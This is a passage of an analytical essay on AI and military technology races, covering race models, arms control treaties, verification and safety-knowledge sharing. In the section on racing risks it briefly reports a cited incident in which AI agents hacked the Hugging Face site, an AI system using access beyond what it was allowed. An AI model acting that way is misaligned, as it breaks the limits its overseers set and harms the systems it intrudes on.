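*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reconsiders this result for two states competing over a dangerous military technology. It keeps most of the earlier model but drops the assumption that the state with the best performance always wins. Instead, a state whose performance is ahead by *l* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*ml*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning, so luck decides most close contests. When *m* is 20, the same lead gives it an 88 percent chance.

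More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because compromising on safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. As decisiveness (*m*) approaches zero, both states choose complete safety, whatever they know about each other.

Publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous or safer, as the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. The effect reverses if the capabilities are 1 and 0.2. When capabilities are private, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5 because its rival could be close behind. When they are public, it sees that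 it leads by 0.8 and raises safety to 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 20 percent.

Whether a race is more dangerous when capabilities are public or private depends on how decisive it is. Public knowledge adds danger when states are evenly matched, but if luck matters more and a small advantage no longer settles the outcome, these states have much less reason to sacrifice safety for it. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and a little luck hardly changes their calculation. The public race therefore becomes safer faster than the private one as decisiveness falls. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6.

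The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. The older model is the extreme case of the newer one, in which luck plays no part. Even then, publicity can help if enmity and μ are low, as in the last row of the table. In both models, states are safest when they don't know even their own capabilities, though no institution could bring that about.

Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness should help early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and may do harm near the end. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. They spent heavily, and in 1945 they went ahead with the first test even though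 the physicist Edward Teller and others had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had by then made look very improbable. The race with Germany cannot fully explain the project's risk-taking, since it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

The other cases are suggestive rather than conclusive. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The model implies that a country that discovers such a lead should relax, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The space race fits better, since Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme little priority until the Soviet Union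 publicly launched Sputnik in 1957. But both cases mainly show states speeding up, while the model is about how much safety they give up when they do.

A developer that loses an AI race may still build and test dangerous systems, so the loser's safety level can also affect the chance of disaster. In the model, both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. When enmity is 1, states do not know their capabilities, and both sides' safety counts equally, each state chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered, unless it would have been almost completely safe in that case.

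### Knowing what a rival can do and knowing what it is doing

In both of these models, states choose once and cannot respond to what they see. The first way out of the worked example works only if they can respond. It also requires different information about a rival, whether it is being hasty rather than how capable it is.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that watch and react to each other, although they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can speed up or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

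The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh express this danger as an equivalent constant rate of disaster. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level with safety cannot settle into a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing whatever happens is no longer stable, and each firm does well to slow down. Between these thresholds, both racing and a safe pace are stable. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a danger of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets slightly less by slowing down while its rival keeps racing (0.3396 per unit of its initial profit) than by racing on (0.3448). It would gain by slowing down if its rival were willing to do the same after catching up.

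When the danger of running ahead is in the middle range, the threat of a renewed race can keep both firms to a safe pace, but only if they notice breaches quickly. AI companies often have more capable systems than those they have released, and the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the danger never rises too high, restraint collapses once the delay in discovering a rival's progress exceeds some limit. Restraint can survive any delay if the danger is high enough, but even very prompt disclosure does not produce it when running ahead carries little danger.

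Transparency can make a race more dangerous when there is no agreement and still be necessary for an agreement to hold. An institution might try to support an agreement without adding to the danger by certifying that each state is following agreed safety practices while keeping its inspectors' other findings confidential. That would be difficult with AI because records of how a developer uses its computing power, for example, would reveal much about both its conduct and its progress.

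### When disaster is worse than losing

In the worked example, disaster is only slightly worse than losing, at 0 compared with 0.2. If each state valued disaster at −0.68 or lower, care would be its best choice whatever its rival did. Fearing disaster more has the same effect as the second way out, minding a rival's victory less, because only the relative gaps between winning, losing and disaster affect the choice.

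Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be in each state's own interest. In their model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the harm of a catastrophe, *C*, relative to the value of a safe win, which they set at 1.

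For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance about the other. Between these values they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust, and an agreement would make the most difference here. More uncertainty about whether the technology is possible lowers the thresholds to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

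The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and nobody can measure *C*. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. It does refute the claim that racing must always be in a state's interest. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes to show that governments are becoming more worried, but these are weak evidence of how a president or general secretary would choose under pressure.

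*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a technology even though they expect to be worse off for it.

The worked example suggests how both results are possible. In it, a state that stays careful against a hasty rival keeps the chance of disaster at 20 percent instead of 35, so the more it fears disaster, the more reason it has to be careful. Suppose instead that one hasty state is enough to raise the chance to 35 percent. A state facing a hasty rival then can't reduce the danger by holding back, so it does better to race, however terrible the disaster would be. If both states held back, the chance would still fall to 5 percent. How far fear alone can stop a race therefore depends on how much one state can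 reduce the danger by itself, and an agreement matters most when one state can reduce it very little.

### Is AI development such a race?

The models assume that winning brings a lasting advantage and that both sides are trying to win, but neither is certain for AI. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, losing is less bad than many governments fear, so there is less reason to race. But governments race because of what they believe about the prize, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

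Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this remark as part of a case against racing. They argue first that the United States might lose, and also that a race could lead to war. AI might shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and governments cannot count it the way they count missiles, so each side could overestimate its strength. A state that feared a decisive breakthrough by its rival might attack first, although they find it hard to imagine anyone attacking a nuclear power over a still theoretical technology.

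They are most concerned about losing control of the technology. A race leaves less time for research on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and makes it harder to cooperate on that research. They cite investigations of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules. The incident supports the claim that control is an unsolved problem, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

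Others think winning is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down for safety at the critical moment and let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

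The formula *s* = Δ/*e* gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support, since a larger lead allows more safety. But the leader in that model uses its whole lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American administration would, as it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. They add that China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then accept its terms. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Moreover, a state trying to open up a lead has to race while its rival is still close, which is when the model predicts the least safety. The warning about stopping alone is sound, but it does not apply to a pause that both sides keep and can verify.

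It is harder to tell whether China is trying to win. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and find that China does not publicly talk or act as if it were racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from it. Even American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

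On balance, the evidence suggests that China has not begun a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, though some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not a government's, but companies lead the work in the United States too. A government that hoped to win quietly would also have good reason not to say so. The evidence is a much weaker guide to what China would do if it came to believe that the United States had begun a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could lead China to start one.

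AI companies are competing with one another, but some of their leaders say they would like to go slower. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to let safety research catch up, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, and critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. If the statements are sincere, each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. A national law could give the American companies that assurance about one another, but no national law binds both them and their Chinese competitors.

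A government can hold back without being sure of its rival's intentions. In the worked example, suppose a state is careful until it catches its rival being hasty, then immediately becomes hasty too. If each side catches half of all haste, a state does better with this policy than with haste only if it is at least 57 percent confident that its rival has adopted the same policy. If each side catches 90 percent, about 6 percent confidence is enough. Good inspection can therefore replace most of the trust that rivals lack. However, these figures assume that a state can match its rival at once, and a state that discovers a secret AI programme after a year may no longer be able to catch up.

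## Have agreements slowed technology races?

Arms control agreements are the closest thing we have to a record of rivals slowing a technology race, but they are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that states mostly arm without any agreed limit, and that they spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman find this as puzzling as war, because two rivals that cut their forces in step would keep the same balance of power and save money.

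Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse arms inspections because an inspection good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what an attacker needs. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation for why states don't agree to limit arms is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove this fear by letting inspectors in.

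### Why states refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. In each short period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth *G* more to the cheater than punishment would be. If the attempt fails, the watcher still notices it with probability τ. The two sides together gain *S* from an agreement that spares them an arms race, and the watcher can use this gain to reward compliance. Ignoring discounting within a period, an agreement can hold when

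(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the agreement, multiplied by the most the cheater could lose. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 20 and *k* is 0.2. The watcher must then notice at least 29 percent of failed attempts to arm if each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success per period, and at least 70 percent if the chance is 20 percent. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

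If inspectors who detect more than half of these attempts also learn enough to make an attack tempting, an agreement is still possible when λ is 10 percent but not when it is 20 percent. At 20 percent, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other to attack. If inspections revealed only cheating, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

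We should therefore expect rivals to reach agreements without inspectors where spies or satellites can see enough to verify compliance, and with inspectors where they would see little beyond what they need to check. In other cases, we should expect rivals to fail to agree.

### Battleships but not bombers

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their largest warships. It had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could follow the work through spies and newspapers. The British Admiralty accepted that small violations would escape notice, since it was sure to hear of large ones.

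The Washington treaty and a further treaty signed in London in 1930 held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. But the Washington treaty limited only the size of each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, and not how many a navy could have. Navies then competed by building cruisers up to the limit of 10,000 tons, and the London treaty later capped their total tonnage. The great powers spent less on battleships but kept arming in other ways.

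They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain and France both thought inspectors had done this work well in Germany after the First World War, but Britain would not admit them at home. Its military stores had run so low that ministers feared an inspection would show France that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless. The United States worried about what Japan would learn of American defences in the Philippines.

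Coe and Vaynman's account fits this case closely. The case is also discouraging for emerging technologies, because the limits covered battleships, which were already mature in 1922, but not military aviation, whose uses and dangers were still taking shape.

### Nuclear weapons: stopping the race or limiting the field

After 1945 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to stop the nuclear race almost before it began. The plan drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which concluded that inspection alone would give no security. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) explains that the report predicted endless disputes over which nuclear work was peaceful. The report therefore proposed that an international body control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. Inspectors who found a national uranium mine would then know it was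 a violation without having to establish its purpose.

The Baruch Plan did not slow the nuclear arms race. As Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, the Soviet Union refused the plan's strict monitoring and sanctions. It tested its own bomb in 1949, though President Truman had insisted that it never would. There was distrust of inspections on the American side too. A 1951 CIA report quoted by Coe and Vaynman warned that more thorough inspections would expose more American secrets.

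The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 had an easier goal. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, while other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that only North Korea has withdrawn. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because a government that wants nuclear weapons can refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel refused, and all three have nuclear weapons.

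Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for selection effects by separating the NPT's effect from the inclinations of the states that joined it. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how readily it accepts such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Ratifying the NPT was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. They suggest that ratification might reduce this likelihood because states learn more about what others are doing through inspections, which makes cheating riskier, and because domestic politics can help hold a government to its promise.

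This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a country's attitude to treaties in general may be a poor guide to how much it fears a particular neighbour. Fuhrmann and Lupu also tabulated 13 quantitative studies of the question. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* uses their table to show how widely the findings vary, and asks whether statistics can identify the effect. This is difficult because nearly every country has joined the treaty and very few have ever tried to build a bomb.

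Alliances are the strongest rival explanation. Countries such as West Germany and Japan had American protection and so had less need for their own nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. This pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the treaty itself. South Korea ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a secret weapons programme, so a statistical study could easily attribute the effect of American pressure to the treaty. Cost is another explanation, because making bomb material is slow and expensive, and many governments would never have tried anyway.

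Even so, the NPT probably helped, because it gave the great powers a rule to enforce and inspectors to report violations. But it did not slow the leaders, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. In the race models' terms, the treaty reduced the number of teams but left those in front free to compete.

### Germs and gas

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. The nuclear powers did not think they were giving up much. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts of the time, who thought biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". These weapons might also infect the side that used them.

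The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a vast secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

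Trager nevertheless thinks the convention has done some good. Only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and no scientist could admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the convention. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of agreements on weapons of mass destruction, also judges them favourably, though it finds that some have had more impact than others. The convention plausibly made biological weapons disreputable and slowed their spread, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which lied about its programme.

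The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors. Trager attributes the difference to chemical weapons being more useful on the battlefield. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, announced that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

Few treaties have produced such a tangible result, but not all of it is due to the treaty, because the US Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile. The total also excludes anything that governments hid. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over the stock it had declared, but the organisation's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

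### American and Russian limits, and their end

The American-Soviet agreements show that arms control depended heavily on how well each side could monitor the other. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, while SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without permission. But SALT I was a shallow agreement, so better surveillance may have made possible only a deal that required little of either side.

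The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, eliminating a whole class of land-based missiles. These missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and factory methods. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles. Some cheating could still go undetected, but both sides now thought the risk acceptable.

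The last agreement in this line was New START, signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed on-site inspections. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

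President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, but President Trump declined and called for a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Russia and the United States reportedly made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). In the autumn, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the two countries had no treaties, tacit understandings or talks on limiting their arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. A few older agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force.

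Other countries' arsenals complicate any replacement. China is building up its forces. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, and Russia wants future talks to take British and French weapons into account, VietNamNet reports in *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. An analyst told Cole (2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*) that China had avoided committing to three-way arms talks.

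Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same pledge in 1985, and that the INF Treaty followed two years later. But in those years Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections, deciding that inspections threatened their military's pride more than its power. China's leaders have shown no sign yet of a similar change.

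New START's expiry also exposes a weakness in Coe and Vaynman's account. Both sides had already accepted an inspection system, so the danger of revealing secrets cannot be the main reason the limits lapsed. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses the more basic condition that both sides must want a deal. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) goes further, arguing that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and have no interest in the stability that Americans seek.

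States that oppose the existing order can still sign arms control agreements, as the Soviet Union did with the INF Treaty. States also don't need to share a goal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful limits have usually served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Inspection and the willingness to accept limits also affect each other, because a government that expects a war sees inspections as more dangerous.

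The next few years may show how much New START restrained the United States and Russia. If both stay near 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit was probably close to what they wanted anyway. A rapid rise would suggest that the treaty had held them back, although China's build-up could also cause one.

### When a treaty hides cheating

A treaty can make things worse if it persuades honest states that they face no risk of a rival cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating. If inspectors who would catch half of all cheats find nothing, that chance falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent. If the inspectors would catch 90 percent of cheats, it falls to about 2 percent. A treaty without inspectors provides no such evidence, so the government's estimate should stay close to 20 percent.

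The harm from false assurance depends on what the honest side gives up because of it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, and it still had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Soviet deception therefore did little damage to American defences. The harm would have been much greater if the United States had given up its main deterrent in return.

The usual response to this problem is to improve verification, and governments have sometimes done so. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, but hid a weapons programme that came close to success before the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA had mainly checked the sites Iraq declared. In 1997 its members approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places in states that choose to accept it.

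Iraq also shows how stronger inspection can go wrong. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in the 1990s while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq obstructed visits mainly at his palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded him. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is hard to establish, because Washington might have wanted Saddam gone anyway. Still, the case shows that weak verification can raise false alarms as well as miss real violations.

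Both dangers remain without a treaty. Rivals still have to guess what the other is doing, often with less information. The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, forbade each side to hide its activities from the other's satellites. The end of New START also ended its on-site inspections. A government that would become complacent under an agreement should correct that rather than give up inspections, because without them it would know even less.

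### Have major powers ever given up something they could not replace?

Most of these agreements left the major powers with another weapon that could do the same job. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller states have accepted such restrictions, but they could often rely on a major power for protection.

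The claim depends on the difference between developing a weapon and deploying it. A state that has already done the research can match a rival's deployment fairly quickly, but a rival's secret development may leave it years behind.

| Agreement | Did it restrict development by major powers? | What could they use instead? |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Partly, through limits on ship size and guns | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft |
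| **Outer Space Treaty, 1967** | No, it banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles based on Earth |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Yes | Nuclear weapons |
| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | Partly | The threat of nuclear retaliation |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Yes, it banned production and flight tests | Other nuclear missiles |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | Yes | Conventional and nuclear weapons |
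| **Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996** | Yes, but it never took effect | Designs they had already tested |

The ABM Treaty limited the deployment of missile defences, as Emery-Xu and colleagues say, but it also banned the development and testing of those based at sea, in the air or in space. They are right that such defences barely worked at the time and that the United States withdrew when they began to look feasible. Even so, the treaty lasted thirty years and kept two superpowers from fully pursuing a technology that might have become important.

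The other example is nuclear testing. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and explosive tests are the surest way to develop new designs. The United States, Russia and China had all stopped open testing by the end of 1996. They already had working designs, so they gave up improvements but kept their weapons. This restraint is now in doubt. American officials accuse China of a secret test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing, as the Arms Control Association reports.

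The claim holds if it means that no major power has given up a decisive new weapon before having it, but it is weaker if it means that major powers never limit improvements to weapons that matter to them. It is also rather easy to defend, because its defenders can usually point to a substitute for a weapon that states gave up, or decide afterwards that the weapon was not very powerful. For biological weapons, at least, the British analysts gave their low opinion at the time.

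There have also been very few chances to set a precedent. The Baruch Plan is the only clear attempt to stop rival powers from developing such a weapon at the outset. Even if there had been two serious attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of success, there would be a 49 percent chance that both failed. The lack of a precedent therefore suggests that such an agreement would be difficult, but it is only weak evidence that one is impossible.

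### What this means for AI

AI is more like interwar aviation than battleships, because the same system may write civilian software and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) call this a dilemma, since states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. Inspection is also unusually revealing. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons lose most of their value once a rival has seen them, while explosives remain just as useful after being counted.

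Controlling hardware is more promising, because training the most advanced systems takes large amounts of computing power, and a single company, ASML, makes machines essential for producing the best chips. A limit on the computing power used to train a system would be easier to check than a rule about the system's purpose, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report recommended controlling uranium rather than judging intentions. But developers can train on fewer chips for longer, and any fixed limit would weaken over time as better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power they need.

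Faster progress would also leave less time to respond to a breach. If a secret project needs twelve months and inspectors discover it after four, other governments have eight months to stop or match it. If progress cuts the project to five months, they have one month. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that caps could add to the danger by keeping many competitors close to each other and to a breakthrough. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether verified limits, a club of leading states modeled on the NPT, or an international monopoly would be most feasible.

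Two developments would make an agreement more likely than the historical record suggests. Narrower and safer AI systems might provide most of the military and economic value that governments want, and so substitute for the dangerous ones. Governments might also come to see the most powerful systems as a threat to whoever builds them. That would make AI more like biological weapons, which armies distrusted partly because the weapons could infect their own side.

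Better verification could also help, as satellites did between 1964 and 1972. Researchers are working on cryptographic methods that would show whether a developer had kept to a limit without revealing anything else, as the INF sensor did for missiles. A trusted third party could do the same, though Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to believe it was impartial. With AI, a rival will trust a verification device only if it can examine how the device works, but that knowledge may also help the rival interfere with it.

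The clearest evidence against Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim would be an agreement in which the United States and China each chose not to build a system that it badly wanted and believed it could build, and let the other check that it had complied. It is easier to agree to ban something that neither country yet knows how to make, so such a ban would be much weaker evidence. The treaty on weapons in space was easy to sign for much the same reason.

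## Why would rivals share safety knowledge, and does it make them safer?

An agreement to hold back requires each state to give up something it wants and trust its rival to do the same. Sharing safety knowledge, meaning methods, test results and accident reports that help make a technology safer, requires less. If a rival's accident would also hurt people at home, a state gains by making that accident less likely, even if the rival gives nothing in return. Safety knowledge is also easy to share. A procedure that took ten years to work out may fit on a few pages, and a state that shares it can still use it.

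An accident in one country can affect others in several ways. When a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had acknowledged the accident. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy closed its reactors. Theft can also spread dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives the example of criminals who stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed.

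Sharing has a cost when the same knowledge makes the rival stronger. Suppose it lowers the chance of an accident by *r*, and the accident would cost the sharing state *h*. Suppose it also raises the rival's chance of getting ahead by *w*, which would cost the sharing state *v*. Sharing pays if

*rh* > *wv*.

If sharing a safety method cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points, and being overtaken would be twice as bad as the accident, a state should share the method as long as doing so raises the rival's chance of getting ahead by less than 2.5 points. No government can estimate these numbers precisely. But the increase in the rival's chance, *w*, differs greatly from one method to another, so rivals may sensibly share some safety methods and withhold others.

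### Locks for a rival's bombs

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks stop anyone from setting off a nuclear warhead without a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had good reason to want Soviet warheads locked too.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on his study to explain why this transfer was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

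Ding argues more broadly that a technology's complexity helps determine whether rivals can share it. If a device is simple, one side can describe the principle and let the other build its own version. Sharing a complex device requires long contact between engineers to pass on know-how that is hard to write down. That contact may expose weapon designs, so it usually requires trust that scientists on both sides have built over years.

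American and Russian weapons scientists had some of this trust by the 1990s. In 1988 they had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their laboratories worked together on guarding bomb material and making warheads safer. When China asked for help with warhead locks in the same decade, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about weapon design. American and Chinese laboratories did hold some exchanges on protecting nuclear material, but these ended after American accusations that China had stolen weapon secrets. After the September 11 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but withheld its advanced locks. Pakistani officials, too, suspected that American hardware might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

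The Soviet Union of the early 1960s was a more dangerous enemy than China in the 1990s, yet it received American help with warhead locks and China did not. Hostility alone can't explain what the United States shared, which supports Ding's emphasis on complexity. But the Soviet Union also had far more warheads aimed at America, so the United States had more to gain from making them safer. A handful of cases, all involving help from the United States, can't fully separate these explanations. It is also hard to know whether the American designs made Soviet weapons safer, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control their warheads tightly and might have developed locks anyway.

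Political support for sharing can also disappear after sharing has begun. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago, but their rivalry has since stopped official joint work on nuclear security. Chinese and American experts still met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that co-hosted the talks.

Even so, China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power often leads the world, Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research. Foreign safety knowledge may be part of the reason, but China also has many new aircraft and reactors, which are generally safer than old ones.

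### How nuclear operators check each other

After Chernobyl, the companies and agencies that run nuclear plants concluded that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. American operators had reached the same conclusion in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. In May 1989, during the Cold War, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded a worldwide version, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, led the effort. Virtually every operator of a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to WANO.

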